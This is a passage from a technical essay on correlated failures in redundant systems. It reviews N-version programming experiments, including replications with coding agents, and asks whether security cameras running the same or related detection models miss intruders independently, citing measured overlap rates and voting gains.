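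The missile problem contains many such either-or steps, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case for this kind of masking, which is a good reason not to apply the figure of 1,255 to other software. But specifications full of either-or steps are ordinary, so we still can't assume that separately written programs fail independently.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quoting the objections one at a time.

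The critics said students had written the programs casually, as a class assignment, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They called the problem small because its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for a flight-control experiment at Avizienis's university, UCLA. They also said the UCLA experiment had given a different result. Its six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

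Knight and Leveson replied that all the university experiments had used students, and that their own programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 cases were an entry requirement for the study, and the programmers had done their own testing before that. The 64-page specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the teams less room to differ. Most importantly, the UCLA team had counted identical faults. A voter compares outputs, so the relevant measure is how often versions fail on the same input, which the UCLA team had not tested statistically. The UCLA programs also ran on only 1,000 simulated inputs, too few to reveal much about rare failures.

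Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson had counted a system failure whenever a majority of versions failed in any way, although a vote produces a wrong answer only if the wrong versions agree with each other. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, as the critics had proposed. Each result was yes or no, so any two wrong answers to it had to agree. They got the same numbers as before.

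The reply is convincing on whether the versions failed independently, which the experiment was built to test, and the critics offered no measurement of independence of their own. But they also claimed that more disciplined development would leave fewer shared faults, and a later experiment gives that claim some support. Bishop reports that a joint project of the University of Iowa and Rockwell, which Lyu helped to run, tested programs much more heavily before accepting them and found only two similar faults, each in two of the 12 versions. After the first acceptance test in that project, three versions voting together were on average about 13 times as reliable as a single version. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their conclusion applied to one problem and did not mean that N-version programming never works.

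### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs written by teams that had no contact with each other can still fail on the same inputs, even when the specification has no flaw. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in work done at NASA. Their paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, starts from all the programs that might have been written to a given specification. For an input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee call this share the intensity of coincident errors, and it is now commonly called difficulty.

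Now draw two programs at random. For a fixed input, the draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The probability that both fail on an input from normal use is the average of this over all inputs, which gives the same formula as for cameras that share a miss probability $q$:

$$P(\text{two fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

Here $E[\theta]$ is the failure rate of an average program, so $E[\theta]^2$ is the probability that two programs both fail on the same input if their failures are independent. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the failures are independent if and only if every input is equally hard, and they doubt that this is true in most applications.

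Suppose that 1 percent of inputs have difficulty 0.5 and the rest have difficulty 0. An average program then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of inputs. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 of all inputs. This is 100 times the rate of 0.005² = 0.000025 that we would expect if their failures were independent. Although the programs are reliable overall and the teams never met, a failure by one program means that the input is hard, so the next program has an even chance of failing too.

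Voting does not reduce the failure rate in this example. On a hard input, each of the three programs fails with probability one half, and the probability that a majority fails is also one half, so the triple fails on 0.005 of inputs, the same as a single program. If one correct program were enough, as one alarm is enough with cameras, the triple would fail only when all three programs did, on 0.00125 of inputs. That is a quarter of the single-program rate, but 10,000 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently.

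When more than half of programs fail on an input, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program, and adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee give an invented example in which seven versions are the best number and adding more raises the failure rate. In another, no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail, and an average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in this example it takes 17.

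The theory also explains how the programs in the 1986 data could fail together so often when their failures were only weakly correlated. By the published counts, two of the 27 versions drawn at random both fail on about 13 inputs in a million, which is 26 times the square of the average failure rate. The correlation between their failures averages only about 0.02, but the programs fail so rarely that even this is large compared with the average failure rate. Three versions drawn at random all fail on about one input in a million, some 3,000 times the cube of the average rate.

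Eckhardt and Lee specified that their result describes programs drawn from a population. Two particular programs may, by chance, fail on entirely different inputs, even if some inputs are harder than others.

### When the teams use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw every program from the same population. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), dropped that condition. If one team works by method A and another by method B, an input that is hard under A may be easy under B. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

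$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

For programs written by different methods, a covariance replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so these programs can in principle fail together less often than independent ones.

The earlier example shows how different the methods must be for the programs to fail together no more often than independent ones would. Suppose each method has difficulty 0.5 on 1 percent of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the two sets of hard inputs are the same, both programs fail with probability 0.0025, as before. If the sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together, and the covariance is −0.000025. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the probability is 0.00125, still 50 times the figure for independent failures. To match that figure, the methods can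 share only 1 percent of their hard inputs.

Bishop describes a case where failures were negatively correlated. In a European project on reactor protection software, researchers switched individual faults on and off in pairs of programs and counted the joint failures. Some pairs of faults coincided far more often than independent faults would, and some far less. In the most negative pairs, the fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs never failed together. Nobody had planned this. Most of the strongly positive pairs came from problems in the requirements that both teams had received.

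### The same test on an aerospace program

In 1985, NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored another experiment on multi-version software. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) report it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace navigation program. According to *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*, teams of two wrote the versions and sent more than 200 questions about the specification.

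The program estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on the four faces of a half-octahedron. Some of the sensors may be faulty, and the program has to identify them. The versions went through 75 acceptance tests, then 1,196 certification tests, then more than 900,000 simulated inputs. This application has little of the either-or logic that can mask errors, so if masking had been the only source of dependence, the versions should have done well.

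The programs still failed together. In their reply, Knight and Leveson say the study reached the same conclusion about independence as theirs. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced the failures to what the programmers had misunderstood. The program makes six comparisons to check whether the readings on each pair of faces agree. A bad sensor makes the comparisons involving its face fail. Three teams assumed that three failed comparisons would always share a face. Five teams made no proper provision for four failed comparisons. They wrote this mistake into their code in different ways. Of the 15 possible combinations of four failed comparisons, one version went wrong on all 15 and another on only three, so both went wrong on those three.

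*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in 20 separately written versions of a program, of which less than 12 percent showed any positive correlation. One fault appeared in 14 versions, but most of the shared faults were trivial and proper testing would easily have found them. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

It is less clear how much voting helped. In their reply, Knight and Leveson give average failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a thirtyfold improvement. Bishop puts the average improvement at only fourfold. His figure probably deserves more weight, because he wrote after the study was published and they wrote before. He adds that the improvement varied widely among triples. Depending on the operating mode, between 60 and 80 percent of them masked every failure, and some of the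 others were hardly better than a single version.

In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the same navigation program again, using a corrected specification and about 1,200 acceptance tests. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) report the results in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. (Lyu had earlier criticised Knight and Leveson.) On 100,000 further inputs, only four of the 34 versions failed. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, while the independence model predicts about 62. By Knight and Leveson's 1986 test, this experiment gives no reason to reject independence.

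However, the total combines two departures from independence that nearly cancel. Versions 22 and 34 contained related faults and failed together 25 times, when about eight joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, when 17 joint failures would be expected, because version 29 failed only in exceptional states of the system and version 22 failed mostly in normal ones. So few versions failed that another batch of students could easily have produced more or fewer joint failures than expected. But the result supports the critics' view that a clear specification and thorough testing can remove most of the shared faults.

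### Coding agents take the place of students

The cost of writing a program several times limited N-version programming to a few specialised uses. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs by themselves, have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used them to repeat the missile experiment with the original specification, the 200-case acceptance test and a million random inputs.

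The researchers combined five agent systems with 23 language models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the acceptance test. Most of the rejected attempts had produced no usable program. On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, a better record than the students', but the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, which is 29 standard deviations above the 115.36 expected if they had failed independently.

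Most of the 115 expected coincidences come from the one very bad version, which would overlap with almost any other by chance. This makes the ratio of 3.7 look mild next to the students' ratio of ten. Within each language the excess was much larger. The Pascal versions had 419 coincident failures, compared with the 2.7 expected if they failed independently.

The published counts exactly fit a simple pattern of dependence, in which 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on another ten. Sixteen of the 18 failed on those 419 inputs and nowhere else. They came from different agent systems and all three languages, so a designer who chose three of them for their variety would have got the same fault in all three.

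Ron and colleagues found the fault by reading the code. Two of the 15 conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Like the students' mistake about straight lines, this is a geometry error that an able programmer could make independently. A second, smaller group of faults arose because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The models also share much of their training data, and some belong to the same family, so the 69 combinations were not independent of one another.

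Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible triples and took a vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a triple, and 11,844 triples had no failures. They regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting did help, but the averages overstate how much, because the single worst version accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average version would have failed only about 173 times. Voting works very well against one bad version, but it could not correct the failures on the 419 inputs when two members of a triple had the common fault, which was the case for 31 percent of triples.

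### Two hundred problems instead of one

A single specification may be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. None was among the largest models available, and several were small. The researchers discarded every solution that failed any of three basic tests, much as an acceptance test would, and compared the rest in pairs.

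Two solutions that fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests are expected to share $F_iF_j/T$ failures if they fail independently. On ordinary inputs, the overlap exceeded this by two standard deviations on average, and about two thirds of pairs deviated significantly. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the average excess rose to 3.4 standard deviations. Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation that their baseline treats all tests as equally hard. But it is the right baseline for checking whether failure rates can safely be multiplied, because multiplying them makes the same assumption. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, the dependence comes from unequal difficulty.

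The choice of model affected overlap the most. Solutions by the same model overlapped more than solutions by different models. The programming language made a smaller difference, and the style of prompt made almost none, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them contained the same mistake. They determined whether cells on a grid were connected from totals such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the cells were arranged. A test suite with other inputs might have shown them failing together.

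Voting raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 percent for a single solution to 90 percent with three and 91 percent with five. These gains were 43 or 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

### Better than one version, worse than independent ones

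Three of the experiments published enough detail to compare what voting achieved with what independence would have promised. The figures are failures per million inputs, averaged over all versions or all possible triples:

| Experiment | One version | Three versions voting | Three versions voting, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 702 | 37 | 1.1 |
| Cai and colleagues, 34 versions | 1,391 | 3 | 3.4 |
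| Ron and colleagues, 48 versions | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

Comparing the last two columns shows whether the failures were independent. In 1986, triples failed more than 30 times as often as calculated, and with the coding agents more than 400 times as often. Only the Hong Kong programs failed at close to the calculated rate, and that was because two errors offset each other. Nobody could have known in advance which of these cases a new set of programs would resemble.

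The first two columns show that redundancy helped in all three experiments. The students' triples failed about a nineteenth as often as single versions, and the agents' triples about a third as often. An engineer can therefore reject the independence calculation and still have good reason to build the redundant system. But a measured improvement from voting is not evidence that the failures were independent, so it doesn't justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities together.

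Voting improves on the average version, but a designer may have a better one. In both missile experiments some versions never failed, so voting could not have done better than those versions alone. Nobody could have identified them from the 200 acceptance tests, though, so voting was a sensible precaution. In the contest problems, it was possible to tell which model was stronger. The best pair of models that Nogueira and colleagues found solved 97 percent of the problems by voting, while the stronger model in that pair solved 98 percent alone.

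## One detection model on many cameras

In the experiments on separately written programs, every program received the same input, so any protection had to come from differences between the programs. When a camera network runs one learned detector, only the pictures differ, so any protection has to come from them.

Knight, who ran the missile experiment with Leveson, also studied this arrangement. In *Data Diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1986) proposed running the same software on several related inputs and choosing among the outputs. They observed that faults often cause failures only in special cases, and that some programs can accept the same problem in many logically equivalent forms. A program that fails on one form may therefore succeed on another.

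Whether identical copies of a program fail together depends on a condition that Littlewood and Strigini (2000) set out for British nuclear operators in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*. Each possible input is a point in a space, and a faulty program goes wrong on certain sets of points, called failure regions. Identical copies that receive the same point all fail or all succeed. Copies that receive slightly different points, perhaps because each reads its own sensor, may behave differently, but this is likely only if the failure regions are small compared with the distance between the inputs.

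For a learned detector, each point is a picture. If the model misses a person only in one exact arrangement of pixels, the next camera will almost certainly record a different picture and raise the alarm. But when the model misses people in most pictures taken in a certain kind of weather, the next camera's picture probably lies in the same region. Nobody can map these regions for a real model, so the evidence has to come from experiments and from what we know about how conditions vary between cameras.

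### From shared conditions to a joint miss

The argument against multiplying the cameras' miss probabilities runs as follows:

1. Identical copies of a model give the same output on the same picture.
2. Some of what makes an intruder hard to detect, such as the weather, the light and the person's appearance, stays the same from one camera to the next.
3. A miss at one camera therefore raises the chance of a miss at the next.

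The earlier model, in which each intrusion has its own miss probability $q$, puts this into numbers. Let $S$ be the scenario, meaning everything about an intrusion that all the cameras share, and write $m(S)$ for the value of $q$ that it produces, the same at every camera. Then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ miss}) = E[m(S)^n],$$

where $E$ is the average over scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs. Reliability engineers explained failures of redundant hardware in this way before anyone applied it to cameras. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, builds on a 1987 model by Hughes, in which common-mode failures arise because a component's failure probability varies with its operating environment.

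The formula looks like the one for programs that share a difficulty function, but the randomness has a different source. Eckhardt and Lee drew programs at random and held the input fixed. Here the program is fixed and always gives the same output for a given picture, so the randomness comes from the exact pose, angle and distance at which each camera catches the person. If those details rarely change the result, $m$ is close to 0 or 1 in each scenario and the cameras nearly always agree. If they matter more than anything the cameras share, $m$ hardly varies between scenarios and multiplying is nearly right.

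Suppose the three cameras in the invented example face three kinds of conditions:

| Conditions | Share of intrusions | One camera misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| Middling | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.0022 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.216 |
| Average over all intrusions | | 0.10 | 0.022 |

Each camera still misses one intruder in ten, but all three miss the same intruder in 22 cases per thousand, compared with one per thousand if their misses were independent. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in hard conditions. The probability that conditions are hard rises from 0.10 to 0.60 after the first camera misses, and to 0.91 after the second also misses. From then on, each extra camera cuts the chance of a complete miss by only about 40 percent, compared with 90 percent under independence.

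The nuclear industry has used the same kind of sum for reactor protection. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, consider a protection system with two channels, X and Y, which fails only if both do. They sort the demands on it into types and write

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_i f_i\, p_i^X p_i^Y,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of demands of type $i$ and $p_i^X$ and $p_i^Y$ are the channels' failure probabilities on that type. In the case behind their paper there were fewer than 20 types, and the reactor's safety case already contained hardware estimates for each. If either channel has the same failure probability for every type, the two channels fail independently, however much the other one varies. So an assessor could safely multiply the cameras' joint miss probability by that of a sensor that performs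 equally well in all conditions.

Bishop and colleagues also warn that the sum assumes independence within each type. If demands of one type differ, the result can be too optimistic. In the camera example, the hard conditions might really be two equally common cases, one with a miss probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.9. The average would still be 0.6, but all three cameras would miss 38 intruders in a thousand instead of 22. An assessor who sorts intrusions by weather but ignores differences in people's appearance could make this mistake.

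### The same model on nearly the same picture

Identical copies of a model don't always give identical outputs. In *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, Li (2025) ran models with fixed weights on a CPU, on a GPU and in compiled form, and compared the outputs. Of 672 comparisons, 72 percent agreed within the set tolerance. Loosening the tolerance a thousandfold raised the pass rate only from 71.4 to 73.8 percent, so rounding alone probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Li attributes most of them to differences in ordering and to operations that some platforms only partly support.

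In one of Li's cases, differences of less than one part in 100,000 changed the order of overlapping candidate boxes, so the step that removes duplicates kept different boxes. A fixed sorting rule removed the disagreement. Without such a rule, two cameras with different hardware might disagree about a borderline person even if they received the same picture. This gives a little protection against shared misses, but not enough to design a security system around, and engineers have good reasons to remove the disagreement.

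Differences between the cameras matter more. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks with each one. One image classifier with fixed weights then labelled every photograph. In one case, an untouched phone took two photographs about a second apart, and the classifier labelled one correctly and the other incorrectly. The researchers traced much of the disagreement between phones to image compression and to the processing that turns raw sensor data into a picture. They found no evidence that the phones' processors or operating systems contributed much.

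The classifier was right on between 59 and 64 percent of the photographs from each phone. On about 15 percent of the displayed pictures, it was right for at least one phone and wrong for at least one other. Cidon and colleagues present this much disagreement as worrying, and it is for anyone who wants an app to behave the same on every phone, but it provides very little redundancy. If errors were independent, the phones would have disagreed on about 90 percent of the pictures, and all five would have been wrong together on about 1 percent. The published figures imply that all five were wrong together on between 23 and 37 percent.

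The phones had almost the same view of a flat screen, so the experiment provides little evidence about cameras that see a person from different sides. But it does show that a single model repeats all but a small part of its errors when the lens, sensor and image processing change.

### Different views of the same intruder

Cameras along a path differ in angle and distance, which is the most serious objection to using one $m$ for all of them. If camera $i$ has its own function $m_i$, the formula becomes

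$$P(\text{all } n \text{ miss}) = E[m_1(S)\,m_2(S)\cdots m_n(S)].$$

Some differences between cameras don't make their misses any less dependent. Suppose the second camera in the example stands closer to the path, which halves its miss probability in easy, middling and hard conditions alike. It now misses one intruder in 20. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for a miss at both cameras, but the correct figure is 0.020, four times as high. The correct figure was also about four times the product with the original second camera. The closer camera is worth having, but it doesn't make multiplication more accurate. Multiplication becomes more accurate only if conditions that are hard for one camera are easier for the other, as when the sun shines into only one lens.

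How much of a person a camera can see changes with the view. Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking*, measured how often a widely used detector found people in seven videos of pedestrians. Overall, it found a given person in a given frame with probability 0.529, but this probability depended strongly on how much of the person other people and objects left visible. Someone hidden from one camera may be visible to another, which makes the cameras' misses less correlated. This probably helps less at a perimeter than on a street, since a perimeter is rarely crowded.

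The same measurements also support using a common $m$. The videos showed different scenes, with averages of about eight to 45 people in view, but one curve relating visibility to detection fitted all of them fairly well. The detector apparently responded to the same condition in much the same way wherever the camera was.

Neighbouring cameras usually have similar weather and light. In *ECCO*, He, Kossmann and colleagues (2025) studied video systems whose models lose accuracy as the scene drifts away from their training images. They observed that cameras close to each other, such as fixed cameras around a plaza or drones flying in formation, often go through similar changes at similar times.

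Many of these systems retrain a separate small model for each camera, but the models can still share weaknesses because one large "teacher" model usually labels the new frames for every camera. People whom the teacher fails to label are likely to be a problem for all the small models. Separate retraining also takes a lot of computing power, so He and colleagues group the cameras whose scenes have changed in similar ways and retrain one shared model for each group. In a trial with three drones, one shared model retrained on a single graphics processor did about as well as three separate models with a processor each. With equal resources, group retraining improved accuracy by 6.7 to 18.1 percent over the leading alternatives.

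A site that adopted this method would probably miss fewer people at each camera. However, the cameras most likely to face hard conditions together would also share the same model. An assessor who looked only at each camera's accuracy would see the improvement but miss this dependence between cameras.

### Many frames, few fresh chances

A camera may record an intruder in a hundred frames or more, which would make a miss very unlikely if the frames were independent. With an even chance of recognising the person in each frame, the model would then miss the person in all of ten frames only about once in a thousand passes.

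But the 0.9 in the example already includes this benefit, because it applies to the whole pass. It is also evidence that the frames are not independent. If they were, a camera would miss one person in ten over a hundred frames only if the model detected people in about 2 percent of frames. It is far more plausible that the model detects most people in many frames and a few people in hardly any.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, examined this problem for self-driving cars. A tracker is a program that links detections from successive moments into the path of one object, and it usually treats each missed detection as independent of the others. Motro and Ghosh instead gave every object a hidden state, detectable or not, which tends to persist from one moment to the next. The detector always misses an object in the undetectable state.

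They illustrate the difference with a car that a detector had followed for some time, lost for three time steps and then found again. Suppose the detector misses 5 percent of the time, and the tracker was 99.9 percent sure that the car existed. If misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, so the tracker lowers the probability that the car exists to 0.11. If misses persist, with a half-life of one time step, that probability falls only to 0.875. This implies that three misses in a row have a probability of about 0.007, more than 50 times the independent figure, even though the average miss rate is the same.

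Modelling persistence in this way helped their tracker only slightly. On a standard tracking score out of 100, it added 1.3 points with a simple detector that used laser measurements, 0.8 with a combination of camera and laser, and 0.2 with the strongest detector. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the strongest detector left few unexpected misses, partly because the tracker already allowed for objects hidden behind others. The small gain therefore suggests that a good detector leaves fewer such misses, at least for cars on a road, but it is not evidence that the remaining misses were independent.

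Some misses are brief. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector finds in one frame, loses in the next and finds again in the one after. Using extra frames works very well against these brief misses, which seldom lead to a missed intruder. The intruders who pass a camera without an alarm are mostly those the detector keeps missing from frame to frame.

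Surveillance software also tends to discard isolated detections. In the system described in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), a detection counts as an event only after it persists over several consecutive frames, because single frames produce too many false alarms. The paper reports that this reduces sensitivity very little. That is plausible for someone the model detects easily, but the loss is larger for someone it detects in half of frames. Over ten independent frames, the model is almost certain to detect that person at least once, but has only about a one in two chance of detecting them three times in a row.

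### Thresholds and human review

Installers can set a different alarm threshold for each camera, so cameras running the same model can behave differently. A lower threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. On the same picture, the camera with the higher threshold misses everyone the other camera misses and some people it catches, so their misses overlap as much as their miss rates allow. The overlap is smaller when the pictures differ, but the difference in thresholds doesn't cause that reduction.

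Tuning helps most with people whom the model scores just below the threshold. In the phone experiment, most of the pictures on which the phones disagreed were borderline, and the classifier had low confidence in both its right and wrong answers. A person who scores very low at every camera would remain undetected at any threshold the operators could tolerate. For the same reason, a weakness in the model that someone knew about in advance would recur at every camera.

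Human review of alarms can reject false ones, but it doesn't fill this gap because a miss produces no alarm to review. A guard watching live video might still notice the intruder, but that is a separate means of detection with its own miss probability. The assessor would need evidence of how well it works on the people the software misses.

### Five cameras or five models

Nagao and Machida (2026) compared the two kinds of redundancy directly in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They fitted five cameras to the front of a simulated car and drove it through a virtual town in CARLA, a driving simulator that records the true position of every object. The cameras were all at the same height, with one in the centre and the others 0.3 and 0.6 metres to each side of it. Each camera took 2,000 pictures.

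One design ran a small detection model, YOLOv8n, on pictures from all five cameras. The other ran five different models on pictures from the centre camera only. Both designs therefore started from the same version, YOLOv8n on the centre camera, and added four more.

The researchers used a measure, coverage, that doesn't depend on how a system combines its results. For each picture, they listed the real objects and any false detections by any version, then found the share of the list on which every version was wrong. Coverage is one minus the average of this share over all pictures. It is the best result that any way of combining the versions could achieve. YOLOv8n on the centre camera had a coverage of 0.806, which rose to 0.903 with five cameras and to 0.956 with five models.

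The shares left uncovered are easier to compare with what independence would predict:

| Versions | One model, several cameras | Several models, one camera | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.096 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.044 | 0.0003 |

The last column assumes that every version errs as often as the first. If errors were independent, five versions would leave about 0.0003 uncovered. The actual figure was roughly 350 times as high with five cameras and 160 times as high with five models. The assumption understates the error rates of the added cameras, which scored worse than the centre one on a standard measure of accuracy. But even if each added camera had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have left only 0.012 uncovered.

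Adding a second, different model removed half of the uncovered errors, while adding a second camera removed only a fifth. Two models on one camera covered as much as one model on five cameras.

Nagao and Machida also report how often every version was right, so the correlation between two versions' errors can be calculated. It is about 0.75 for YOLOv8n on the centre camera and its neighbour, and about 0.41 for YOLOv8n and the second model on the same picture. With a correlation of 0.75, the beta model predicts that 0.118 would remain uncovered after five cameras, somewhat more than the 0.097 observed. The difference may be due to the outer cameras, whose views differed most from the centre.

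These figures don't transfer directly to a security perimeter. Cameras 0.3 metres apart see nearly the same thing, so the correlation of 0.75 is probably higher than it would be for cameras tens of metres apart. The researchers also scored every camera on the objects visible from the centre, which counts against the extra cameras because an object could be displaced or partly hidden in a side view. The models were small. Larger ones would miss fewer objects, but their misses on different cameras would not necessarily be more independent.

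Other features of the measure make redundancy look better than it is. The list of objects grows whenever a new version adds a false detection. Suppose a picture contains four real objects and every version misses the same one, leaving a quarter of the list uncovered. A new version that also misses that object but adds a false detection lowers the uncovered share to a fifth without finding the missing object. The second camera achieved the same proportional reduction, so part of the measured gain may come from how the researchers counted. A picture with no objects and no false detections also counts as a complete success, although a security assessor cares only about pictures with someone in them.

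Coverage also counts false detections as errors, and a false detection is covered if at least one version avoided it. A security system in which any camera can raise the alarm would still pass that false detection on to the operator. So 0.903 is not the probability that five cameras detect an intruder, and the remaining 0.097 includes shared false alarms as well as shared misses.

Combining the results was harder than one would expect from the coverage figures. When the researchers kept all detections from all versions, the accuracy score, which also penalises false detections, fell from 0.522 with one camera to 0.387 with five. With several models on one camera, it rose to 0.588 with four models, then fell to 0.563 with five. Scoring the side cameras against the centre view probably explains some of the drop with multiple cameras, but the extra cameras must also have added false detections.

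The study also tested other combinations of models on the centre camera, including YOLOv8n with two relatives from the same family. Pairing YOLOv8n with one relative gave a coverage of 0.845 or 0.855, depending on the relative, about the same as adding a second camera (0.845). All three family members together reached 0.869, and one model on three cameras reached 0.867. Using a different model on each camera may therefore add little if the models are closely related. However, the study didn't test a system that varies the camera and the model together, which would be the obvious design for a site that could afford it.

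## Different models trained on similar data

A site could buy its three cameras from three suppliers, each with its own detection software, so that the models differ as well as the cameras. But models with different names may still share much of what determines which people they miss, and buyers learn little from a brand name about where the software came from. The assessor would have a better reason to multiply the models' miss probabilities if the three models had nothing in common.

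### What different suppliers can share

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that AI systems that write, defend and test software can be alike at six layers, including their training data, the model they descend from, the vendor and the surrounding tools. Changing vendors removes only some of these similarities, because different vendors usually train on overlapping public data. An established standard for software verification defines two organisations as independent if they are technically, managerially and financially separate. Ghanem points out that organisations can meet this standard and still license the same model. He provides no measurements, but three camera suppliers could also be separate companies that license the same model.

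Training images are the most obvious thing detectors share. Labelling enough pictures is slow, so developers rely on public collections such as MS-COCO, a popular set of photographs with labelled everyday objects. If a collection contains few examples of some kind of person or scene, every model trained on it starts with the same gap. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that two detectors of different design rarely detected small pedestrians, and attributes this to both being trained on few small objects.

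The labels have gaps too. The original labels for MS-COCO's 5,000 test pictures mark about 37,000 objects. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) notes that two later projects relabelled the collection and marked 41,000 and 47,000. Some of the difference may come from rules about when a group counts as one object. But *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) shows examples of missing, misplaced and misnamed boxes in all four datasets it examined. An unmarked person counts as background during training, which pushes every model towards ignoring similar people. Tests on the same collection don't count the failure to detect an unmarked person as a miss, so they can hide misses that the models share.

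Most developers, like Stubbs and colleagues, build a detector by fine-tuning an existing network, which means they continue training it on their own images. The less of the network they retrain, the more their detectors will have in common. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which several small classifiers all use the output of one pretrained network that stays fixed. Even if the classifiers start from different values, they can learn similar decision rules, so adding more of them helps little.

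The software may also be the same. A camera maker can license its detector from another company, or put its own name on a camera that another company built. Two such brands would run identical copies of one model, and the assessor would wrongly believe that the models differed. Suppliers have little reason to publish such arrangements, so the documented cases of shared components come mostly from research. *DRAFE* (2026), for example, combines three detectors for traffic images from different cities. Its developers fine-tuned the detectors separately so that they would make different errors, but they used the same curated public collection to pretrain all three and the same managed dataset to fine-tune them.

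Even if suppliers shared no data or software, their models would still have some similarities because they all work from camera images. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares the factors that affect different pedestrian detectors. The camera-based detectors differed little from one another, and all depended strongly on distance and apparent size. Detectors that used lidar depended more on the pedestrian's speed.

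### Changing one ingredient at a time

Commercial detectors differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which shared factor matters most. In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues studied the factors separately by training small networks themselves. Some networks read handwritten letters, and others sorted the tiny colour pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The researchers trained two networks at a time and measured the correlation between their errors on new pictures. Between pairs, they could change the architecture by adding a third layer of filters, change the method for choosing random starting values, or split the training pictures into two non-overlapping sets.

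When the two letter networks had the same images, architecture and initialisation method, the correlation was 0.71, below 1 because their random starting values still differed. Changing the architecture, the initialisation method or both left it at 0.71. Training the networks on disjoint sets of images lowered it to about 0.58. On CIFAR-10, disjoint training images lowered it from about 0.73 to 0.65, and the other changes again had little effect.

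This did not reduce the number of joint errors, because the individual networks also became less accurate. The formula for two sensors gives the share of pictures on which both were wrong:

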